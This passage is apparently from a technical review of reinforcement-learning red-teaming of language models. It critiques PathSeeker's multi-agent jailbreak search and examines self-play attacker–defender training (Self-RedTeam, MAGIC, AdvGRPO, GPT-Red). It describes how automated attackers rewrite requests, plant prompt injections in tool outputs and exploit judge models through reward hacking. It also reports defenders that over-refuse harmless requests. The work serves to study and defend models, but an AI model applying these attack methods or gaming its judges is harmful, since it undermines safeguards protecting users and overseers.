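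| Target and measure | Random edits | One DQN agent | Two MADDPG agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, top-1 | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, top-5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, top-1 | 74% | 78% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B, top-5 | 91% | 94% | 98% |

Random edits left almost no room for improvement on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the evidence for using two agents comes mainly from Llama 2 7B. On that model, MADDPG beat the single agent by 20 percentage points on top-1 success but by only 4 on top-5. Allowing five templates instead of one raised the random version's success rate by 17 points but did not improve MADDPG's. A red team that keeps several templates would therefore have gained much less from the second agent than the top-1 results suggest.

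Both measures describe the templates a search produced, and the agents only indirectly, because a good template can come from a lucky rewrite by the helper model. Lin, Ma and colleagues don't specify whether the question agent edits the test questions. Those questions appear to be the same 100 that the agents trained on, so the results don't show how well the templates work on new questions.

### How much could be chance?

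If each version faced a fresh sample of 100 questions, the standard error of the 4-point difference between random edits and the DQN agent would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{100} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{100}} \approx 0.060,$$

or 6 points. The difference is well within sampling error. For the 20-point difference between the DQN agent and MADDPG, the standard error is about 4.4 points, so the questions alone are very unlikely to explain it.

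All versions faced the same questions, which can make a comparison more precise. But the evidence would be weak even if the DQN agent's template worked on every question that the random version's did, plus four more. If the two templates were equally good, all four differences would favour the same template by chance one time in eight.

These calculations treat the templates as fixed. A new search with different random numbers would produce different templates, and Lin, Ma and colleagues report no repeated training runs for this comparison. They acknowledge that randomness in the helper model, the judge and the agents can change the results, but they don't measure by how much.

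Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained a similar single-agent attacker with five random seeds. If their confidence intervals reflect only the differences between seeds, the standard deviation between runs was roughly 2 to 7 points, depending on the target and reward. At 7 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 10, so a 20-point gap would be two standard deviations, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. At 2 points, chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

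MADDPG can vary more than this between runs. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Multiagent Rendezvous* (2020), 3 of 10 MADDPG runs failed to converge on a task in which simulated robots must meet. Convergence took about a million steps. Choosing among five edits is a much simpler task, but 3,000 rounds give two actors and two critics little data to learn from.

### Two agents or a different algorithm?

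The comparison changed both the number of agents and the learning algorithm. The two algorithms can explore differently, which matters when the outcome measured is the best template found. An agent that settles early on a few pairs of edits will produce a narrower range of templates, even if those pairs earn good rewards on average.

Lin, Ma and colleagues suggest that the DQN did worse because it suits smaller action spaces. This is plausible because, over 3,000 rounds, each of the 25 pairs gets an average of 120 trials, while each individual edit gets 600. The explanation also fits the finding by Mohammedalamen and colleagues that a longer list of edits made their attacker perform worse.

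However, a single agent can also avoid learning 25 separate values. It could estimate the value of a question edit $a_q$ and a template edit $a_t$ as a sum:

$$Q(s, a_q, a_t) \approx Q_q(s, a_q) + Q_t(s, a_t).$$

This takes 10 outputs instead of 25, and every round provides information about both edits. But the sum can't represent pairs of edits that work especially well or badly together. *PolyJailbreak* (2025), an attack on models that process images as well as text, uses a related design for its policy. Its single soft actor-critic agent has a shared network with two outputs, one for the discrete strategy and one for continuous settings. If the DQN's problem was a large list, splitting the output might have solved it without a second agent.

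Tests of PathSeeker's other parts make the explanation less certain. Lin, Ma and colleagues trained some versions with only half of the reward and another that edited only the template.

| Version | Llama 2 7B, top-1 | Llama 2 7B, top-5 | GLM-4-air, top-1 | GLM-4-air, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information reward only | 70% | 92% | 89% | 99% |
| Judge reward only | 74% | 95% | 88% | 99% |
| Template edits only | 77% | 97% | 93% | 97% |
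| Full system | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

With only half of the reward, PathSeeker's top-1 score on Llama 2 7B was no higher than the 74% reached by random edits, so having two agents and a centralised critic was not enough. Across both sets of tests on this target, the five alternatives scored between 70% and 78%, while the full system scored 98%.

One explanation is that the parts work only in combination. That would be surprising for the reward, because adding a word count raised success by 24 points even though the judge's score alone is already close to what the test measures. Another explanation is that the full system benefited from a lucky run or more careful tuning. The gains on GLM-4-air were smaller than those on Llama but in the same direction, which is some evidence against luck alone. The full system also reached at least 94% top-1 success on 12 of 13 targets. But GPTFuzzer,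 which picks edits at random, averaged 94.5% on the same 12, so high scores were common even without learning which edits to pick.

### When the judge changes

GPT-4o-mini scored harm during training and also judged whether the final attacks had succeeded. The agents could therefore learn to produce replies that this model scores too highly. Lin, Ma and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, to rescore the comparison with other attacks. The table shows top-1 success for PathSeeker and GPTFuzzer on four targets.

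| Target | PathSeeker, GPT-4o-mini | PathSeeker, Llama Guard | GPTFuzzer, GPT-4o-mini | GPTFuzzer, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94% | 62% | 75% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 88% | 96% | 87% |

With the new judge, PathSeeker's lead over GPTFuzzer fell from 15 points to 3 on Llama 2 7B, and from 19 points to 1 on Llama 2 13B. This drop would be expected if PathSeeker had partly adapted to GPT-4o-mini, but it could also occur if the judges treat partial answers differently. GPT-4o-mini was told to judge safety strictly, and even partly inappropriate content counted as a successful attack.

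Lin, Ma and colleagues didn't report Llama Guard scores for the random and DQN versions, so the 20-point gap on Llama 2 7B depends on a single judge. Changing the judge lowered MADDPG's result on that model by 20 points. The single agent's result might have fallen by as much, since it learned in the same system.

The strongest result for PathSeeker as a whole is on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding Llama Guard cut its top-1 success from 82% to 45% and its top-5 success from 95% to 78%, but the best of the five other attacks reached only 31%. PathSeeker also differs from those attacks in its reward, edits and learning method, so we can't tell how much the second agent contributed without testing a single-agent version on the same target.

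### Fewer queries to the target

PathSeeker sent the target 4,500 requests, 3,000 during the search and 1,500 during the final test. Lin, Ma and colleagues compare this with 50,000 for GPTFuzzer, which ran for 500 iterations on 100 questions. Using fewer requests helps when the target is expensive or limits them. The reduction probably comes from trying each new template on one question instead of all 100, which doesn't require two agents. The random and single-agent versions also ran for 3,000 rounds.

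Counting only requests to the target leaves out PathSeeker's calls to GPT-4o-mini. In each round, PathSeeker uses GPT-4o-mini to edit the question, edit the template, judge the reply and extract its relevant parts, which adds about 12,000 calls over 3,000 rounds. Lin, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that PathSeeker takes longer to run than the other attacks, despite using fewer queries than GPTFuzzer.

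Reusing trained agents on several targets could reduce the training needed for each one. Agents that started with weights learned on another model and continued to learn raised top-1 success from 81% to 93% on Llama 3.1 70B, and from 44% to 55% on the 405B version. This suggests that the agents had learned something general about which edits to choose. But copying the best templates from attacks on five other models achieved 91% on the 70B version and 64% on the 405B version, where it did better than the reused agents.

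### The missing experiment

A fair test would change one part of the design at a time. Five versions would be enough to separate the main explanations.

| Version | What comparison with the previous row tests |
|---|---|
| Random edits | Starting point |
| One agent, with an output for each of the 25 pairs | Learning which edits to choose |
| One agent, with two outputs of five edits each | Factoring the policy |
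| Two agents, with a critic that sees both edits | Separating the agents' networks |
| Two agents, with critics that see only their own edit | Removing the centralised critic |

All the learning versions should use the same actor-critic algorithm, the same inputs and similar numbers of parameters. The critic needs to estimate values for actions, because centralising a critic that receives only the state would have no benefit here.

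In theory, the last three rows should differ little, because the average policy gradient can be the same in all of them once the critics are accurate. A large gap might come from how quickly the critics learn, or from less interference between two separate networks than between two outputs of one network.

The number of repeated runs depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. For a standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and a true difference $\delta$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

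$$n = 2(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. With $\sigma = 7$ points, a 10-point difference requires about 8 runs and a 4-point difference about 48. Eight runs of all five versions would take 120,000 search rounds, less than two and a half times the number of requests GPTFuzzer used for one target.

The helper model should also stay fixed. When Lin, Ma and colleagues applied the same two edits with five different helpers, top-1 success on Llama 2 7B ranged from 12% with Vicuna 7B to 37% with Qwen2 72B, a larger difference than the gap between one agent and two. The final test should use new questions and a judge not used in training, and the target should be hard enough that random edits usually fail.

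*MazeBreaker* expanded the comparison to six other attacks, again on 13 targets, according to its abstract. This can show whether the complete system is useful, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of agents from that of the rest of the design. Kim and colleagues came closer to separating them by training MultiPrompter with and without the extra input to its critic, though their agents didn't have to overcome refusals.

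### Later cooperative attackers

Much of the later work uses a single learning agent, including the attack methods developed by Yoon and colleagues and by Lin, Niu and colleagues. In *xJailbreak* (2025), removing the learning agent lowered the attack success rate from 80% to 77% on Qwen2.5 7B, from 63% to 62% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 78% to 63% on GPT-4o-mini. Learned choices made little difference on two of the three targets, which is similar to the result for PathSeeker's single DQN agent.

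A paper can have "multi-agent" in its title without training several agents, as with the attacker built by Ikramullah and colleagues. *MetaCipher*, presented at AAAI 2026, combines a multi-agent framework with reinforcement learning and reports strong results within as few as 10 queries. *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 11 percentage points over other attacks, with up to 7.9 times fewer queries. These gains again come from comparing complete systems, so they can't be credited to cooperation alone.

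Jia and colleagues train ReMAS's two attacker models separately. The reward for the model that writes the wrapper depends on how closely the forwarded text matches the rewritten request, so the two models never have to divide the credit for a shared reward. Separate training works only when designers can define a useful intermediate goal. PathSeeker has no such goal for its two edits, because the target's reply depends on the question and the template together.

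## What changes when the defender learns too?

PathSeeker and its successors attack a fixed target. If the target learns as well, an attack that worked a hundred updates ago may now fail, and a defender that refuses every attack may have faced only weak ones. Game theory describes the equilibria such a contest could reach, and Self-RedTeam and MAGIC use it to derive a safety guarantee.

### Best responses and equilibria

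Let $J_A(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be the attacker's average reward when the two sides use policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$, and let $J_D$ be the defender's. A *best response* is a policy that earns the highest average reward against a fixed opponent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ that are best responses to each other, so that for every alternative $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$,

$$J_A(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \ge J_A(\pi_A, \pi_D^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J_D(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \ge J_D(\pi_A^*, \pi_D).$$

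In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so $J_A = -J_D$. A *general-sum* game has no such restriction. The payoff table for two editing agents is general-sum, and its two equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B), have different values. In a two-player zero-sum game, a given player's average reward is the same at every equilibrium, so it matters less which one training finds.

Suppose a defender can patch only one of two attack styles. The table gives the share of attacks that succeed.

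| | Attacker uses style A | Attacker uses style B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender patches A** | 10% | 50% |
| **Defender patches B** | 70% | 10% |

If the defender patches A, the attacker should switch to B. The defender should then patch B, and the attacker should return to A. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The attacker uses A 40% of the time, the defender patches A 60% of the time, and 34% of attacks succeed. Against a defender that always patched A, the attacker could raise this to 50%. The increase over the equilibrium rate, here 16 percentage points, measures how *exploitable* a policy is.

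Many attacks can still work at equilibrium. An equilibrium guarantees safety only if the defender is also assumed to have a safe reply to every prompt.

### The Red Teaming Game

Ma and colleagues describe their 2023 work as the first to treat the red-teaming of language models as a game. Their Red Teaming Game has two levels. At the lower level, each side writes a sentence token by token, which is an ordinary single-agent problem that ends when the sentence does. Training at this level improves single sentences. At the upper level, attacker and defender take turns in a conversation, with each sentence as one move, and the method searches for equilibrium strategies over the whole conversation.

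Their solver keeps a population of policies and treats the choice among them as a game, called a meta-game. Its table is like the one above, but with a row or column for each policy instead of each patch or style. They solve it with Nash solvers and *fictitious play*, in which each side repeatedly chooses its best response to the opponent's average past behaviour. If the defender has patched A in seven of ten rounds, style A would succeed 28% of the time and style B 38%, so the attacker uses B next. The choices keep switching, but in a finite two-player zero-sum game the averages converge to an equilibrium.

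The population is meant to prevent mode collapse. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an attacker trained against a fixed target asked about stealing in 54.7% of its questions and about killing in another 23.1%. They also report that their game has a "spinning top" shape, meaning that many policies of middling strength beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. A defender that beats one such attacker may lose to another, so a single opponent is a poor test.

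Ma and colleagues prove that their solver converges to an approximate equilibrium. Such proofs normally assume that each round of training finds something close to a best response, which reinforcement learning on a language model can't guarantee.

### One model in two roles

Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses one language model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request. The aim is to make a harmful request harder to recognise as harmful, or to make a harmless one look suspicious without making it harmful. As the defender, the same model answers the rewritten request. In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes, and the other role receives only the final text.

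A judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing exactly when the prompt is harmful. The attacker earns the negative of both. If each reward has size 1, the totals are as follows.

| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker |
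|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

The defender loses reward for refusing harmless prompts, which discourages blanket refusal. The last row is a weakness because, if the attacker disguises a harmful request well enough for the judge to label it harmless, the defender loses no more reward for a harmful answer than for a refusal.

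Besides the zero-sum reward, both roles earn a reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer, and the attacker earns another for preserving the intent of the original request. Without the intent reward, the attacker could, for example, turn harmless requests into harmful ones. The defender also receives half of the requests unrewritten, so it keeps training on plain ones.

### The equilibrium argument

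Liu, Jiang and colleagues, who built Self-RedTeam, prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. The proof rests on five premises:

1. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1, and a safe reply earns at least 0.
2. The game is zero-sum.
3. The attacker can send any prompt.
4. The defender can refuse any prompt, and a refusal always counts as safe.
5. Each policy is a best response to the other.

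Suppose the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt at equilibrium. By the third premise, the attacker could send that prompt every time, which would hold the defender's average reward to −1. The attacker is already playing a best response in a zero-sum game, so the defender's equilibrium reward can't be higher than −1. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so it isn't playing a best response, which contradicts the fifth premise.

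The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed reply to each prompt, while a language model samples its replies. Suppose the equilibrium is worth 0.5 to the defender, and some unusual prompt gets an unsafe reply worth -1 10% of the time and a helpful reply worth 1 otherwise. The defender averages $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on that prompt. The attacker does better with other prompts, so it never sends this one, and the defender loses nothing by not fixing the fault. *MAGIC* makes this objection, noting that the guarantee holds only in expectation.

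MAGIC (Wen, He and colleagues) uses a stricter concept, the *subgame perfect* equilibrium, which requires the defender's reply to be the best possible for every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The defender is then safe on every prompt, because if an unsafe reply had any probability, the defender could improve by replacing it with a refusal. The attacker plays no part in this argument. The theorem shows, in effect, that a defender with a perfect reply to every prompt is safe, and the difficulty is in training one.

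Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat the extra rewards as limits on which policies each side may use, and state that the theorem then applies unchanged. But the proof relies on the defender being able to refuse everything, and one of these limits forbids it to refuse harmless requests. The proof would instead need a defender that refuses only harmful prompts, which means assuming that the defender can always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

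### What finite training leaves open

Even a sound theorem about equilibria would not show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Their runs stop after 200 steps. Each step moves the model slightly towards a better response instead of computing the best one, and two sides that learn this way can cycle indefinitely without reaching an equilibrium.

The attacker also explores only a tiny part of the space of prompts. The theorem requires the defender to lose reward for every prompt on which it fails, but in training it loses reward only for prompts the attacker writes. If the attacker settles on a few themes, the defender can become nearly unbeatable on them and stay weak against other prompts.

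Finally, "unsafe" in the theorem means whatever the judge labels unsafe. If WildGuard misses a certain kind of harmful reply, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so the fault can persist even at a true equilibrium. Training with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, gave better results on 8 of 11 safety measures, so the gains don't seem to be specific to WildGuard, though both judges could miss the same kinds of harmful replies.

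The results match this reading. The improvements are large, but the model remains far from safe. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024, on four collections of adversarial prompts. The middle column shows a control in which only the defender learned. Training for both versions also included ordinary answers, to preserve the model's conversational ability.

| Test | Original model | Defender only | Self-play |
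|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

The self-play model answered 96.3% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, compared with 95.6% for the original model. Attacks that adapt to the target were harder to stop. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

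Self-play beat the control on three of the four tests. However, according to the paper's appendix, the control trained on requests that no attacker had rewritten. Some of the advantage may come simply from training on disguised requests, which doesn't require an attacker that learns.

The evidence that a learning defender helps the attacker is more direct. Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained a second attacker against a fixed defender, then sorted its prompts and those of the self-play attacker into 35 tactics. One tactic made up 86.3% of the attacks against the fixed defender, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. Self-play also raised the effective number of tactics from 1.9 to 4.6. But attacks became less varied during co-training in Tava's experiments, so a learning defender doesn't always prevent collapse.

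### Learning without a critic

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGRPO (the system in *Learning to Attack and Defend*) all train without a critic. The critic for a prompt-editing attacker is a small network, but the critic for a language model is usually another language model. It would also have to predict rewards that shift whenever the opponent learns. With one reward at the end of each message, simple averages of rewards can supply a baseline using much less memory and computation.

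Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, a simplified form of PPO that compares each reward with the batch average. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found it important to calculate this average separately for each role. Suppose the defender is winning, with an average reward of 1 against the attacker's −1. The pooled average is 0, so an attack that earns −0.5 would count as a failure even though it is 0.5 above the attacker's average.

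GRPO compares outputs only within a group for the same request. If the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, an output with reward $r^{(g)}$ has the advantage

$$\hat{A}^{(g)} = \frac{r^{(g)} - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If four attacks on one request score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the successful attack has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. This method requires several replies and judgements for each request.

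If all four attacks earn 0, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The defender has the same problem when it stops every attack, so neither side learns when one of them always wins.

### How AdvGRPO trains both sides

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained separate attacker and defender models from comparisons between pairs of outputs, a method called AdvGame. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues report that Paulus's team chose this method after finding GRPO unstable for the task. Bullwinkel's team then made GRPO work with three additions, in a method called AdvGRPO.

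The attacker trains alone before the two models train against each other. When both started untrained, the defender dominated, because refusing a weak attack is easier than discovering a strong one. The two models then take turns training, ten updates at a time.

The third addition is a way to combine the rewards. The attacker earns one reward for the target's reply and another for the quality of its prompt, including how well it keeps to the goal. The defender earns $1 - \mathcal{A}$ on harmful requests, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack reward, and a helpfulness reward on harmless ones. AdvGRPO scales each reward within its group before adding them, a technique called GDPO, and then scales the sum over the whole batch. The example shows the difference this makes for a batch of four attacks on one request, with equal weights.

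| Attack | Attack reward | Prompt reward | Add, then scale | Scale, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.09 | −1.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.90 | 0 |

If the rewards are added before scaling, the prompt reward hardly matters because it varies so little. Scaling each reward first gives both equal influence. This can give the prompt reward too much influence, since attacks 1 and 4 now tie although only one succeeded, but the designer can correct that by weighting the rewards differently.

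Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the additions one at a time and trained each version with three random seeds. Every version trained stably, so these experiments don't explain the instability that Paulus and colleagues encountered. The full method had the lowest average attack success rates, but the margins are uncertain. Without the attacker's initial training, the rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points across seeds. On HarmBench it rose from 4.9% to 7.1%, a smaller but more consistent difference.

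The next table compares defenders built on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that each one answered.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
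| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame stopped the most attacks but refused nearly a fifth of the harmless requests. The larger attacker produced a safer defender than the smaller one, which supports the idea that a defender learns more from a stronger opponent. The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from Paulus and colleagues and should be read with caution, because results for the same system vary between papers. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam answered 96.0% of the harmless requests on the same base model, while Wen and colleagues report 90.4%. Small differences between systems in such tables could come from the choice of checkpoint or evaluation settings.

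AdvGRPO's attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may be why the defender remained weak on DAN, whose prompts differ in style from the attacker's.

### Separate models for attack and defence

Wen and colleagues argue that training one model as both attacker and defender produces conflicting gradients, because the same weights must improve at both roles. MAGIC therefore uses two models. The attacker first learns from worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. GRPO then updates the two models alternately. *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, keeps the single-model design, so it isn't settled whether the attacker and defender should share weights.

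On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC reduced the attack success rate on WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3%, while Self-RedTeam reached 25.5%. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, MAGIC reduced the rate from 36.3% to 5.5%, compared with 23.7% for Self-RedTeam. Qwen3Guard judged these tests and had also supplied MAGIC's training reward. In separate tests judged by GPT-4o, MAGIC's lead was smaller. PAIR succeeded on 25.3% of requests with MAGIC and 31.9% with Self-RedTeam, and the strongest attack still succeeded on 54.7% and 66.9%, respectively. These gaps can't be attributed to separate weights alone, because MAGIC also had a different reward model and a better-prepared attacker.

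In another experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. They trained one defender without an attacker, one against a frozen attacker and one with the full method. The second and third columns show the share of harmless requests that each defender answered.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
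|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method was the least safe of the three on this test but by far the most useful. The defender trained without an attacker refused half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. Training against a learning attacker seems to have taught the defender more about telling harmful requests from harmless ones than about refusing.

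A defender can also face changing attacks without a second learner. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree search to find injections that still work against the current defender, and only the defender's weights change. The search favours injections whose effect appears several steps after the agent reads them. Yang and colleagues report that training reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. They also show why fixed training attacks prepare a defender poorly. Rewriting 48 known injections to be less conspicuous, while keeping the same goals, raised their success rate against one existing defence from 8.3% to 54.2%.

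### When neither side seems to gain

Training curves are hard to interpret when both sides learn. If the attacker's success rate holds steady at 30%, both sides may be improving at the same pace, or neither may be improving. The usual remedy is to save copies of both models during training and test every saved attacker against every saved defender. If the attacker is improving, its later copies should succeed more often than its earlier ones against the same defenders.

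Wen and colleagues ran this test with 320 HarmBench requests. MAGIC's attacker improved at first, then the defender caught up and the attacker's progress slowed. They interpret this as an equilibrium, but an attacker that had stopped finding new attacks would produce the same pattern. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that its attacker broke released defenders from MAGIC and another co-trained system, LSA, in 92% to 100% of cases, using about 3 to 21 queries on average, so those defenders were far from having a safe reply to every prompt.

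The defender's own training measures can also be misleading. In one experiment in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the defender learned from pairs of good and bad replies. By the eighth of twelve rounds, it favoured the good reply more strongly than the original model did on every recent training pair checked. Yet late in training the attacker still succeeded 57% to 65% of the time, about as often as against a frozen defender (51% to 67%). In a variant called "half step", where the defender also learned, the attacker succeeded only 25% to 35% of the time. With one seed, these differences could be chance, but perfect scores on training pairs clearly didn't make the defender hard to attack.

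### GPT-Red

By far the largest experiment of this kind is OpenAI's. In July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, described an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It mainly writes prompt injections against agents that browse the web, read email or edit code. The training loop has seven steps:

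1. The system draws a task, with a conversation, a set of files and one of several defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and what the attack should achieve.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, such as changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns 0.
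5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system checks whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed its original task, and calculates both rewards.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

In step 3, the attacker searches for each attack by refining it over several tries. In a test with an untrained attacker, this worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

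Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments to find out what self-play contributes. They trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could refine its drafts, and an attacker that learned. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on new tests. Liu, Yin and colleagues' sentinel had also gained from training against an attacker that learned. Later versions of Wallace and colleagues' attacker beat earlier ones against nearly every saved defender, so the attacker wasn't just adapting to its latest opponent. An attacker trained alone did well mainly against the defender it had practised on, and was more prone to mode collapse.

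In early runs with a single learning defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Including several defenders, each robust to different attacks, rewarded the attacker for identifying which one it faced. To test this, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks found for each defender against the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which shows that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders. Because the defenders in this test weren't learning, the result supports using several opponents but doesn't isolate the effect of co-training.

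Wallace and colleagues compared the models with human attackers using scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. They removed the human-written attacks, had the models write new ones and tested all of them on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and did better when it could refine its drafts. GPT-Red, which could also refine its drafts, succeeded far more often than GPT-5.5 or the human attackers. The researchers caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

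GPT-Red then generated training attacks for GPT-5.6. In a held-out exercise modelled on the same competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, a rate that had fallen steadily since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. It resisted at rates from just over 50% to 89% on the strongest GPT-Red attacks and on whole types of task that the researchers had kept out of its training.

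The attack success rate of below 4% is an average over individual attempts, and a patient attacker can make many. In the tests of GPT 5.6 Sol described earlier, an attack was far more likely to succeed within 15 attempts than in one. The held-out exercise also used GPT-Red, the same attacker that had helped to train GPT-5.6. The scenarios were new, but a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't test for. On the other hand, the exercise left out the additional safeguards that surround a deployed model.

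The equilibrium proof for Self-RedTeam doesn't carry over directly to GPT-Red, because GPT-Red's rewards are typically asymmetric. Suppose the attacker earns 1 for achieving its goal, and the defender earns 1 for resisting and finishing its task. When the attack fails, the rewards add up to 1 if the defender finishes, but 0 if it abandons the task in confusion. The attacker gains nothing from causing this confusion, so an equilibrium could leave the defender easy to confuse. Some of the simpler environments do reward whichever side wins, often symmetrically. Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training is general-sum by nature, because attacker and defender have different goals that aren't exactly opposed. Wallace and colleagues base their case on experiments rather than an equilibrium.

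### Populations on both sides

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained populations of four attackers and four defenders on code review. An attacker either hides a weakness in a working program or makes a harmless edit of similar size, and a defender has to tell which. The attacker gets no reward unless the program runs and passes its tests. If the program is meant to contain a weakness, a real exploit must also succeed against it in an isolated test environment. These checks run the code instead of using a learned judge, which removes one of the gaps between theory and training. Pahwa and colleagues note that a defender's reward keeps rising when its attacker stops improving, so they measure progress against outside attackers and older opponents.

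Their method, PRPO, has no critic and uses the population as a baseline. Several policies with the same role face an identical task and the same frozen opponents, and each one's reward is compared with the average of the others':

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \ne i} R_k.$$

Here $m$ is the number of policies compared. A hard task or a strong opponent lowers all the rewards together, so its effect cancels. If rewards have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between two policies on the same task is $\rho$, the variance of the advantage is

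$$\sigma^2(1-\rho)\frac{m}{m-1}.$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho > 1/m$. With the two policies used in the main experiments, the correlation must exceed 0.5. At 0.7 the variance falls to $0.6\sigma^2$, while at 0.3 it rises to $1.4\sigma^2$, so comparing policies can add noise.

In one controlled comparison, replacing the same-task baseline with an average over other tasks lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. In another, PRPO reached the same accuracy as a version that used several attempts by one policy as the baseline, as GRPO does, with half as many runs of the resource-intensive code checks. These results support comparing policies on identical tasks, but they don't show how much a population improves on a single attacker and defender.

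On four programs that the defenders hadn't seen in training, PRPO's reviewer reached 64.8% accuracy, averaged over safe and vulnerable edits, where guessing would give 50%. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on security data by 5.5 points and Claude Opus 4.8 without further training by 4.4 points. Pahwa and colleagues also applied the method to jailbreaks, with the defender acting as a guard. The attack success rate fell from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard, as measured by a judge that wasn't used in training.

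## How far can measured attack success be trusted?

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful. An attacker can raise it by making the target fail more often or by drawing harmless replies that the judge mistakes for failures, and the attacker earns the same reward either way. Raising a score without achieving the result it should measure is called *reward hacking*.

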